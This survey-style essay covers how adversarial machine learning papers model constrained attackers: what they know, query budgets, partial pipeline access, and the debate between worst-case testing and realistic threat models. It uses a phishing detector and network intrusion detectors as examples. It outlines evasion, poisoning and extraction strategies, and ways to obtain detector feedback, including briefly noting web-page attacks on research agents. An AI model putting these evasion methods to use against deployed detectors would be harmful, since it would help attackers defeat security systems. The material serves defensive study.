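# How Realistic Are Constrained Attackers in Adversarial Machine Learning? Limited Knowledge, Query Budgets and Partial Pipeline Access

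## How papers describe an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spam filters, malware scanners and face recognition gates all learn their rules from examples, and anyone they block has a reason to look for inputs that get past them. Early work, around 2004, was on spam filters. In 2013, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently found that following a model's gradient, which shows how each small change to an input changes the output, was an effective way to fool both simple models and neural networks. NIST counted more than 11,354 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

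Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, while one who can only upload a file and read the verdict has to estimate or guess. A constrained attacker has limited knowledge of the system, can send it only a limited number of inputs, or can reach only part of the chain that leads from data to decision. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that researchers increasingly study such attackers because they consider success under constraints more realistic and therefore more important. Judging that reasoning first requires an exact description of the attacker's knowledge and access.

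Four kinds of attack recur. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained system mishandles it. In poisoning, the attacker changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to copy its behaviour or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

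### The four elements of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Biggio, Corona and colleagues built their framework on these elements in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), and Apruzzese and colleagues use the same four.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector, which serves as the running example here. Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or a shop to collect passwords. The detector works on images of web pages. Several classifiers each handle one task, such as deciding which company a logo belongs to or finding a login form, and together they produce a phishing score. The system uses that score to block or allow the page, and sends doubtful cases to human analysts.

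The phisher wants the page to pass as harmless, a goal called evasion. Suppose the system gives each page x a score g(x) and blocks every page that scores above zero. A page that scores just below zero would be blocked if the company lowered its threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who makes g(x) as low as possible. NIST sorts attackers' goals by what the attack damages: the integrity of the system's decisions, its availability to other users, or the privacy of the data and the model.

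An attacker's capabilities are what they can control and how much they can change it. The phisher controls everything on the page, though the page must still fool a human visitor. Research on images usually replaces that requirement with a limit on the size of the change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write this limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D is a measure of the distance between them and ε is the largest distance allowed. For malware, they consider it more apt to require that the altered program still do its harm. An attacker may also have capabilities earlier in the process, among which NIST includes control over the training data, the model's parameters and the learning algorithm's source code.

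Biggio and colleagues treat the attacker's strategy as an optimisation problem determined by the other three elements. The phisher must find the x′ that minimises g(x′) while keeping D(x, x′) ≤ ε. An attacker who knows g can solve this using its gradient. An attacker who does not know g can train or obtain a surrogate model to stand in for the target, solve the problem on the surrogate, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the target.

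### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge can be divided by the component of the system it concerns. For the phishing detector, the training data are the page images the company collected, each labeled with a verdict. The features are the quantities the system computes from an image before it judges the page. The algorithm is the type of model and its training procedure, and the parameters are the values that training produces. Biggio and colleagues list these four components and add feedback from the deployed system as a fifth.

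An attacker can know one component perfectly and another not at all, so a phrase like "perfect knowledge" needs to specify which components are known. The experiments in that same 2014 work used support vector machines, a family of classifiers that was popular before neural networks became dominant. The attacker with perfect knowledge knew the features and the exact decision function. The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the algorithm, and had to learn a surrogate. Neither attacker knew the training data.

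Attackers also differ in what they know about a defence. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), treat this knowledge as a separate category with different levels: the attacker may know the defence and its settings, know the method without the settings, or have only a list of candidates. They found that none of the 83 recent papers they gathered on attacks against image classifiers used any information about a defence. They say this is because such information belongs mainly to adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs against a particular defence.

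Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, start from a case that fits no simple category. A commercial malware detector may run a publicly known architecture on private data. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls that a program makes, and others are undisclosed, such as a program's reputation score. Their FAIL model describes an attacker of such a system along four dimensions, each with its own questions:

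- **Features:** Which features does the attacker know about? Can the attacker see their exact values?
- **Algorithm:** Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, the training procedure, the learned parameters?
- **Instances:** How much of the training set does the attacker hold, and is it enough to train a good surrogate?
- **Leverage:** Which features can the attacker change, and what else changes with them?

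Leverage is a capability, while the other three dimensions concern knowledge. Suppose the phishing detector also weighed the age of a site's domain name. A phisher can redraw a logo but cannot make a new domain older, and the domain's age might cancel whatever the new logo gained. An attacker can also change a feature without knowing that the detector uses it. For example, a phisher who blurs a logo may alter the text the detector reads inside it, without ever learning that the detector reads that text. Suciu and colleagues also measured how well attacks work as each dimension is restricted. They used the model to find papers that leave a dimension unstated, where a supposedly weak attacker may be stronger than the description suggests.

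### What a query returns

Attackers who cannot see inside a system often learn about it by sending inputs and watching the response. How much they learn depends on the form of that response. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them partly by what the system returns to the attacker before the attacker commits to a final input.

If an outsider could query the part of the phishing detector that matches a logo to a company, it might return a score for every company it can recognize, scores for only the five most likely companies, or just the name of the most likely one. An attacker might also get no output at all, like someone who writes malware for a victim whose scanner they cannot reach. When there are only two possible answers, returning the top score is equivalent to returning all scores, since a probability of 0.93 for "phishing" leaves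 0.07 for "harmless".

Suya and colleagues think deployed services are most likely to return only the top scores. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each. ClarifAI, a company that sells image recognition, returned scores for at most 200. Yet Suya and colleagues found only one attack, out of 164, designed for this setting. NIST divides attacks more coarsely into score-based attacks and decision-based ones, in which the attacker sees only the final label. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that most papers they read give even less detail and merely call the output "a probability".

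The query budget is the number of inputs that an attacker may send to the target and observe the response to. It is separate from the form of the output, so a usable description gives both, for example "500 queries, each returning a label". Fees, rate limits and the fear of arousing suspicion keep budgets small, but customers can query a model without limit if a company ships it to them inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides the model's parameters.

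### The pipeline around the model

Outside the laboratory, an attacker seldom sends input directly to a model. The model is part of a pipeline that runs from data collection and training through preprocessing and the model to the final decision. When a phisher publishes a page, the detector must first obtain an image of it and prepare that image for the classifiers. The classifiers score the image, and further rules turn the score into an action. Doubtful pages go to the analysts, whose verdicts the company uses to improve the system. In other systems, some inputs never reach a model. For example, network intrusion detectors typically send traffic that matches a known attack signature to a branch that uses no machine learning.

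A threat model that covers only the machine learning model therefore omits most of the chain. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that someone who knows every parameter of the classifiers but nothing about the preprocessing has limited knowledge of the system. They ask authors to be equally careful with "access", which may mean reading a component or writing to it. A phisher who can add pages to the training set has write access to it, but may have no other access to the system.

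The same paper sorts whole systems by what their users can see and do. An open system has public source code. The paper's examples are OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A closed system is proprietary. Its users can typically send inputs and see outputs, but they cannot inspect the code or components. Some closed systems, like Google Translate, are free to use, while others, like ClarifAI, charge a fee or cap queries.

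With an invisible system, ordinary users may not see the output either. They use something else, such as a company network or a social media site, while the system acts on their behaviour in the background. Its effects may reach them late or mixed with those of other systems, so they may not know whether anything happened, when, why, or what changed.

The category depends on the observer, since any system is open to its own developers. The phishing detector is both closed and invisible to the phisher, who could see a verdict only by subscribing to the company's security product, visiting the phishing page and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist. This amounts to a label-only query with an unpredictable delay. Until the page is listed, the phisher cannot tell whether it was judged harmless or the verdict has not yet arrived.

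### What "white-box" and "black-box" mean

Most papers summarise the attacker with a single label. Roughly, a white-box attacker knows everything about the target system, a black-box attacker knows nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. But what counts as "everything" or "nothing" varies from paper to paper.

Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from papers on evasion. Co and colleagues give a white-box attacker "complete knowledge of the model architecture, parameters, and training data". Shan and colleagues also call their attacker white-box, but theirs knows the architecture and parameters and has no access to the training data. Hui and colleagues describe nearly the same attacker, who knows almost everything about the model except its training data, but call the setting gray-box.

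Papers also use "black-box" inconsistently. The black-box attacker in Co and colleagues' paper has no surrogate data, whereas the one in an earlier paper led by Suya has ready-made local models for the same task. Suciu and colleagues found another conflicting pair, in which one black-box attacker knew the full set of features and the other had only the raw data from which the system computes them. Success rates for such different attackers are hard to compare, even when both papers use the same label.

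Definitions still vary in newer work. NIST set out to standardise the vocabulary in 2025, and by its definitions someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data is a gray-box attacker. That would make the attacker of Shan and colleagues gray-box. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) counted the training data as part of white-box knowledge, while *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defined white-box attacks only as those that use the model parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training), defined gray-box as anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. In August 2026, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still used all three terms.

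The terms "white-box" and "black-box" also often leave unclear which components the attacker knows about. Many definitions cover only knowledge of the model, although an attacker deals with a whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend referring instead to perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and always naming the component. Naming the component matters as much as changing the adjectives. *ATHENA* (2020), which proposes a defence built from many weaker ones, includes tests with a "zero-knowledge" attacker who knows the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model but does not know that the defence exists.

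### Which attacker is weaker

Describing attackers component by component lets us rank some of them. Attacker A is weaker than attacker B if B can do everything A can do and more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum formalize this idea by treating each kind of information as an oracle, a device that answers requests. One oracle dominates another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second one's answers from the first one's. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Parameters dominate both, because an attacker who has them can run the model directly.

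An attacker's place in this order can change. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, gives the example of an attacker who starts with only queries, extracts the model, and then works with the parameters.

The order is partial, so many pairs of attackers can't be ranked. An attacker with the training data but no queries can't be ranked against one with 500 queries but no data, because each can do something the other can't. The same is true of an attacker with 50 queries that return scores and one with 500 queries that return labels. Comparisons also require everything else to be equal, including the target, the goal and the limit on changes. For example, an attacker who sees scores but may alter only ten pixels is not stronger than one who sees labels and may redesign the whole page.

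When two attackers can be ranked, every strategy open to the weaker one, A, is also open to the stronger one, B. B's best success rate against a fixed target is therefore at least as high as A's. An attack that works for A also works for B, and a defence that stops every strategy open to B also stops A. Carlini and colleagues rely on the point about defences when they advise testing against an attacker with full knowledge, since robustness to that attacker implies robustness to attackers who know less, "but not the other way around".

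Suppose a phisher with 500 label-only queries gets 40% of test pages past the detector. A phisher whose 500 queries also return scores can get at least 40% past it by ignoring the scores and running the same attack. A phisher with 5,000 label-only queries can do the same by using only 500 of them. The result doesn't show how well a phisher with 50 queries or none would do, because the attack may need more queries than that.

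Now suppose the company changes its detector and establishes that no strategy using 500 score queries gets more than 10% of pages through. Then no strategy using 500 label-only queries does either. If the company had established the 10% limit only for label-only attackers, attackers who see scores might still get 90% through.

Such a limit is hard to establish because an experiment tests only particular strategies, each of which gives a lower bound p(s) on V(A). If the phisher tries three methods against the new detector and the best gets 2% of the pages through, then V(A) is at least 2%, but a fourth method might get 60% through.

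An experiment by Suya and colleagues shows that an attack's poor result can be misleading. They allowed attackers up to 100,000 queries, each returning the top label and its score, to make the model give a specific wrong answer. They adapted a strong existing attack to this setting, and it clearly beat the best earlier attack designed for top scores, but it mostly lost to an attack that uses only the label. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it, so the adapted attack must have lost because of its method rather than the information it had.

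Carlini and colleagues check experiments by comparing attacks that use the gradient with attacks that don't. Those that use it should almost always do better. If they do worse against some defence, the likely explanation is gradient masking, which means the defence has made the gradient a poor guide to harmful inputs without removing those inputs. Someone who tested the model only with gradient attacks would then wrongly conclude that it was robust.

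A proof is needed to cover attack strategies that nobody has tried. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, existing methods could guarantee for some image classifiers that no sufficiently small change to a given picture would change its classification. These guarantees generally applied only to a specific set of pictures, not to new ones.

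## The case for assuming an attacker who knows everything

Many security researchers assume that the attacker knows a system's whole design. The assumption comes from military cryptography and is much older than attacks on classifiers. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) lists six requirements for a cipher for long-term military use. The second is that the system must not depend on being kept secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs' principle. Claude Shannon later restated it as "the enemy knows the system".

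### Secret keys and open designs

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material parts of a system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, rather than the key, a short word or number that the correspondents agree on and keep to themselves. The French army of his day used a code dictionary. If many officers carried one, he argued, the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use it. Officers can memorise a key and change it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could even copy.

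Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite Kerckhoffs' principle often forget the requirement that follows it, that the correspondents can change the key at will. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a general rule from the two: any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Kerckhoffs called replacement essential, but warned against counting on it through a long campaign.

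Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers under the name "open design". They wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they noted that some people used to military security disagreed. These people accepted that protection should not depend on a secret design, but argued for keeping the design secret anyway because secrecy makes breaking in harder and raises the risk of getting caught.

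Kerckhoffs' principle is compatible with that position, because it covers only what designers should assume and leaves open what they publish. The company behind the phishing detector could build it to withstand a phisher who has read the source code, and still keep the code private. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because the attacker must first work out how it functions. But they object to relying on secrecy, and argue that it does indirect harm, since outsiders can't find and report flaws in what they can't see. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, want companies to release their threat models so that customers know which attacks the designers planned for.

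### A game between good and bad hackers

If secrecy hinders both attackers and helpful outsiders, its net effect depends on how each group responds. Park and Park (2026) built the first rigorous model of this effect in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

Their simplest version has two hackers and two systems. Each hacker is bad with probability β and otherwise good. A good hacker who finds a flaw reports it so that the owner can fix it, while a bad one exploits or sells it. Whoever first finds a flaw in a system "wins" that system. A hacker who is alone on a system always wins it. If both examine the same one, hacker 1 wins with probability

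w(s₁) / (w(s₁) + w(s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two hackers' skill levels and w is a function that increases with skill.

The open system costs nothing to examine, and the closed one costs k. Openness here includes publishing code, promising not to sue researchers, and paying them for reports. Winning is worth V_B to a bad hacker and V_G to a good one. Park and Park assume that V_B is larger, since ransom or a sale usually pays far better than a reward for reporting.

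Each hacker chooses a system without seeing the other's choice. If the chance of winning is p_C on the closed system and p_O on the open one, the closed system is the better choice when V(p_C − p_O) > k. Suppose k is 2, V_B is 10 and V_G is 4. A bad hacker chooses the closed system if it improves the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, but a good hacker needs an improvement of more than 50. If the improvement is between 20 and 50 points, bad hackers choose the closed system and equally skilled good hackers choose the open one.

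In an equilibrium, no hacker could do better by changing only their own choice. Park and Park prove that if V_B ≥ 2k, then in every equilibrium the winner of the closed system is more likely to be bad than the winner of the open system.

The closed system could still be safer, because it may have no winner. Suppose someone wins the closed system only 30% of the time, and 60% of those winners are bad. Someone always wins the open system, and 20% of those winners are bad. Bad hackers then win the closed system 18% of the time and the open system 20% of the time, so secrecy helps slightly.

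Park and Park's main result concerns many hackers and many systems, where the closed system's advantage disappears. If five hackers examine a system on average, the chance that nobody does is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the closed system in the example were almost certain to have a winner, and the share of bad winners stayed the same, bad hackers would win it about 60% of the time. With enough hackers, any closed system is more likely than any open one to have a bad winner, and less likely to have a good one.

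The number of hackers this takes depends mostly on how much the motives of good and bad hackers differ. Park and Park calculated upper bounds on the expected number for a population in which a fifth of the hackers are bad. If good hackers value a win half as much as bad ones on average, the bound ranges from 6 to 28, depending on the cost of the closed system and how much skill matters. If they value it 95% as much, the bound ranges from 15 to 4,303.

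The proof assumes that good and bad hackers have the same distribution of skill, that bad ones are overrepresented among the most strongly motivated, and that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a little, the result may fail when the number of hackers is very large, because only the most motivated would then examine anything and the mix of good and bad would become the same everywhere. Park and Park expect the result to still hold for realistic numbers of hackers, but they support this with approximations rather than a theorem.

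Park and Park also count a system as safe once a good hacker wins it, and don't model what happens next. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Park and Park acknowledge that AI tools now find software flaws faster than developers can fix them. They argue that this strengthens their result, because good hackers gain less from reporting a flaw that nobody will fix. But a report that nobody acts on doesn't protect anyone, so the good hackers' wins improve security less than the model implies.

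### Whether the result carries over to learned models

The assumption about fixes is much less realistic for learned models than for ordinary software. A programmer can usually repair a software flaw. If a researcher reports a phishing page that the detector let through, the company can block that page or retrain on it, but phishers can look for another page that works. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had quickly refuted most of the defences proposed against such inputs. Park and Park allow for systems with many flaws by repeating the game, with the system losing some of its value to hackers after each win. For a classifier with a nearly endless supply of harmful inputs, that value would hardly fall, and a good hacker's report would achieve little.

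Openness also helps an attacker more against a learned model than in the game, where it only makes the search easier, and equally so for everyone. Someone who has the detector's parameters can compute its gradient and use it for every page they design. The company's engineers already had the gradient, so publishing the parameters helps them only through what outsiders report.

The game fits other parts of a learned system better. An error in the code that prepares page images for the classifiers is an ordinary software flaw, and one repair removes it. The game may also fit defence methods, because when a researcher publishes an attack on a method, developers elsewhere can stop using that method even if nobody knows how to repair it. Hall and colleagues defend publishing attacks on software partly because other designers learn what to avoid. Park and Park's result therefore supports open research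 on defences more than it supports releasing a deployed detector's parameters.

### Testing against a fully informed attacker

Carlini and colleagues use Kerckhoffs' principle as a rule for evaluating defences. They don't think it's reasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model, so they recommend testing against an attacker who knows the defence's inner workings completely. A company can follow this rule and still keep its parameters private from everyone but its own testers.

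This attacker knows everything but can't do everything. The attacker must still keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε and may not tamper with the model's parameters. One measure of robustness under these rules is the expected worst-case loss,

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where f is the model, y is the correct answer for the original input x, and L measures how wrong the model's output is. For each input the tester looks for the most damaging change allowed, and then averages over inputs. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so testers approximate it by attacking the model as well as they can. Withholding information from them makes the approximation worse.

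Testing a system against a fully informed attacker is useful even if nobody will attack it, because such tests can reveal rare failures that random testing would probably miss. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A test on a million of them has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas a deliberate search may find it. If even a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, chance events probably won't either. This is a good reason to test a self-driving car's vision this way, even though Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make cars misread road signs.

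Researchers test a defence before they publish it, using attacks that others tuned against older defences. The new defence may stop those attacks simply because they were not designed for it. Any real attackers have the advantage of coming later, when they can read the paper and design an adaptive attack against that defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to attack the defence as such a reader would, and they consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

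A weak test can also favour the wrong defence. If a tester uses only standard gradient attacks, a model with gradient masking looks more robust than an equally vulnerable model without it. An attacker who knows about the masking can get around it. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker can recover useful gradients by querying the model for labels, and Anish Athalye and colleagues recovered them in 2018 by optimising a different loss function.

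Nicholas Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker in 2017 to show that some defences failed even under this weak test. Other researchers cited their paper to justify testing only against unaware attackers, and the two came to regret not making their purpose explicit. More recently, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns that defences which work only against black-box attackers may rely on obscurity.

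### Whether such tests demand too much

The strongest objection is that a deployed system may not need to withstand a fully informed attacker. A phishing detector that stops 95% of the phishing pages its customers would otherwise see is worth having, even if someone who knew its parameters could get every page through. And if two detectors both fail completely against a fully informed attacker, a buyer can't use that test to choose between them, though one may be far better against real phishers. Carlini and colleagues agree that a defence for a spam detector whose attackers can't reach the model needs a very different evaluation from a defence for a car's vision system.

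Saltzer and Schroeder suggested comparing the effort needed to break a mechanism with the attacker's resources, which is a useful way to consider this objection. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. That may be enough to deter someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million per second can try them all in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that for many mechanisms nobody can calculate the effort, because attackers can succeed indirectly, for instance by finding an error in the implementation. The effort needed to attack a hidden classifier is similarly hard to calculate, since it depends partly on methods that nobody has invented yet.

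Kerckhoffs faced a version of the objection too, from some officers who held that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key. Similarly, a phisher who finds a page design that passes the detector can reuse it until the company notices.

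Defenders of worst-case testing can also reply that their attacker doesn't know everything. Cryptographers let the defender keep a key secret, and Carlini and colleagues allow a machine learning defence to have secrets that the defender can easily replace and an attacker can't extract with queries. A new random choice for each input qualifies, even if the attacker knows the probabilities, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

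The parameters of a deployed detector make a poor key by these standards. To replace them, the company has to train a new model, and attacks on the old one may transfer to it. An attacker may also obtain the parameters through model extraction. Hiding them may still be worthwhile. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings that a design violating them needs careful review. The company could do this review by testing its detector against an outsider and against an attacker who has the parameters. If the detector stops 95% of the outsider's pages but only 10% of the other attacker's, most of its protection against the outsider depends on keeping the parameters secret.

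## The case for studying constrained attackers

A company testing its phishing detector against an outsider has to decide what that outsider can see and do. Papers that call their attacker realistic usually point to what deployed services return, what queries cost, and how little of the pipeline an outsider can reach.

### The grounds for calling an attacker realistic

Many deployed systems return little information. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) attacks neural networks small enough to run on devices such as doorbell cameras, and its attacker sees only the top label. The paper calls this assumption "highly realistic" because many of the chips that run such networks output nothing else, both to save computation and for security.

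Other papers give reasons why an attacker might send few queries. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), which proposes a defence, sets no limit on queries but assumes that the attacker will send few, since repeated attempts add to the expense and the risk of detection. In *SoK*, a June 2026 survey of attackers who collude at different points in a pipeline, the query budget depends on the attacker's situation. Someone trying to get malware past the scanner on a victim's computer may have a single attempt, while someone with a local copy of the model can query it without limit. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had already defined three attack settings based on such restrictions in 2018.

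An outsider's position in the pipeline also limits what they can do. *JevBreak* (2026) studies language models that make decisions about records, such as a complaint or a proposed change to a program. Its attacker is the person the decision concerns or anyone else who can write into the evidence. This attacker controls one field of the record, but not the other fields or the question put to the model, and pays for each query. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys attacks on AI systems that search the web and write reports on what they find. The most common attacker in that literature can publish web pages but doesn't know what users will ask and can't control the search ranking.

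### Why success under constraints counts for more

An attack that succeeds under tight constraints is a stronger finding than one that succeeds with full access, because anyone with at least the same capabilities can use it. Suppose 20 people could obtain the phishing detector's parameters, while 20,000 others can only publish pages and check the blocklist. Only the 20 can use an attack that needs the parameters, but all 20,020 can use one that needs only the blocklist. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly say that attacks by weak attackers are more likely in practice because the barrier to entry is lower. They even value reports of such attacks failing, and give the example of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic. Its developers first tested attackers who did not know it existed, found that they failed, and then gave them more knowledge and power.

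A constrained attack also threatens more systems. In their review of model extraction research, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) consider a successful attack more threatening when it requires little knowledge, because it also works against services that disclose little about their model and data.

For defences, by contrast, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend using attacks with strong assumptions to estimate the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues still think defences against limited-knowledge attackers deserve research, because companies are likely to face such attackers.

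### The review of 88 papers

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, and on defences against them, that appeared at CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy between 2019 and 2021. They answered twelve questions about each paper. Reviewers worked independently, then met to compare their answers, and repeated this five times.

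Of the papers surveyed, 72% focused on attacks and 52% dealt with evasion. Images were the test data in 63%, although that share fell from over 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021. Only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers have an obvious motive.

The review reports that constrained attackers had become common in attack papers and were becoming more so. One example is an attack by Milad Nasr and colleagues on a network intrusion detector. Their attacker has to alter live traffic without knowing which packets will come next.

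The evidence for an increase is weaker than that for the other findings. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the attacker knew about the model and the type of input, what output the attacker saw, and what power the attacker had over the training data. They declined to derive a trend from these answers because every paper considered a different scenario. When a paper tested several attackers, they recorded only the weakest, reasoning that weaker attackers tend to be more representative of the real world. A count based on their table would therefore include papers that tested a constrained attacker but did not rely on one.

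The targets were also less realistic than the attackers. Only 20% of the papers experimented on real systems, and all of those systems were visible to their users, unlike the phishing detector. Nearly 80% tested a model without the rest of a pipeline. In such an experiment, the researchers choose the query budget, such as 500 queries, and there is no monitoring system to detect the attempts.

### What later reviews add

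Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying the behaviour of image classifiers. Few stated a threat model explicitly, and some stated one that their experiments did not follow, so the reviewers had to infer most of the attackers from the experiments. They sorted the attackers into 24 combinations of the data the attacker held, the output the service returned, and whether the attacker's surrogate model had the same architecture as the target. The papers tended to assume attackers with weak knowledge. Six combinations had no papers, and no combination had more than eleven.

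The reviewers also noticed that few papers studied the intermediate case, in which the attacker has images that suit the target's task but come from a different source than its training data. Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be the most practical case for image classifiers. For example, a company that wants to copy a rival's road-sign classifier can take its own photos of road signs.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) covered more of the field in *FRAME*. As part of a tool that estimates a system's risk from adversarial attacks, they built a dataset of attacks from papers published since 2010 in high-impact journals and conferences. Of these papers, 56% were on computer vision and 21% on cybersecurity. Each combination of attack type and domain in a paper was a separate record, and 52% of the records involved white-box attackers.

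White-box attacks made up about 55% of the records in vision and speech, while black-box attacks made up about 55% in text and cybersecurity and up to 60% in computer networks. Shapira and colleagues suggest that vision researchers can easily obtain models and data, whereas models in the other fields are more often proprietary. Small differences between these percentages mean little, because a language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. But the near-even split suggests that researchers have taken up constrained attackers while continuing to study fully informed ones.

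Research on newer systems assumes limited access more often. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) classified 65 works on language models that also process images, audio or video. They labelled 36 black-box, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and found that the other 9 used several levels of access. Because these labels vary so much in meaning, the 36 black-box works may include attackers with quite different powers.

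### Deriving the constraints from a setting

A more careful way to choose an attacker is to start with a particular system and ask how someone would gain each power over it. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues did this in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) for detectors that watch an organisation's network traffic for signs of a break-in. They worried that unrealistic attacks would lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems or to dismiss machine learning detectors as unreliable. Their attacker already controls at least one computer inside the network and wants to take over more without raising an alarm.

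An attacker with access to a detector's training data could read it to train a similar detector, or alter it to poison the original. To get that access when the organisation built its own detector, the attacker has to find and break into the machine that stores the data, which is often in a separate part of the network. If a vendor built the detector, the attacker has to break into the vendor's systems, which is unlikely to succeed but would endanger all of the vendor's customers. Some detectors retrain on recent traffic, so an attacker could try to poison them just by generating traffic, but without read access they can't tell whether any of it ended up in the training set.

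Getting the complete list of features that a network intrusion detector uses is about as hard as getting the detector itself. But an expert can guess some of them, because these detectors analyse similar things, such as how long a connection lasts and how many bytes it carries. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore consider partial knowledge of the features realistic, and both complete knowledge and complete ignorance unlikely.

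The trained detector runs on a machine that only a few devices can contact and that requires administrator privileges. Even an attacker who reached it might find only unreadable commercial code, or find that the readable source code was stored elsewhere. An attacker who could modify the detector would not need subtle evasion, because the organisation's defences would already have been breached.

**Feedback.** To learn from the detector's verdicts, an attacker has to send suspicious traffic without getting caught, which may mean spreading the queries over days or weeks. The attacker also has to find out the verdicts, and the detector sends its alerts to administrators. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways around this:

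- If the organisation automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, the attacker can watch which connections get through. This requires knowing that the blocking system exists and how the organisation has configured it.
- The attacker can break into the detector's logs or its console, which only administrators can normally open.
- If the detector is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy and query it freely. The attacker must first find out which product the organisation uses, and then build a network that resembles the organisation's.

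Another power in their model concerns what the attacker changes. An attacker who wants connections to appear longer can make the malware pause between messages. Many experiments instead edit the number that represents duration, which a real attacker could do only by controlling the component that computes features from traffic.

By this reasoning, the most realistic attacker alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and can't touch the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues tabulated the attacks published up to March 2021. Of the 39 entries in their table, 17 give the attacker full knowledge of the features and the model, 7 allow unlimited queries, and only 5 alter the traffic itself. Only one entry, a 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, meets all four conditions. It cut detection rates from 99.9% to 70%.

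Other attacks in the table did more damage with more access. One by Wu and colleagues evaded a detector in almost 80% of cases with a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it realistic but less feasible, because the attacker needs feedback. One by Li and colleagues reduced detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but its attacker could read and add to the training data, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider unrealistic. The three experiments used different detectors and data, so their results don't show how much each extra power helped the attacker.

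Apruzzese and colleagues base their ranking of powers on arguments about how organisations usually protect their networks, and don't estimate how often intruders obtain each power. The ranking is also specific to intrusion detection. Unlimited queries are unrealistic against most intrusion detectors, but they were realistic against the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which the paper uses as a comparison. Anyone could install Chrome, visit a page they had made and see whether the browser warned them. Researchers used this unlimited feedback to work out the algorithm, its parameters and its most important features, and then disguised a page so that its phishing score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

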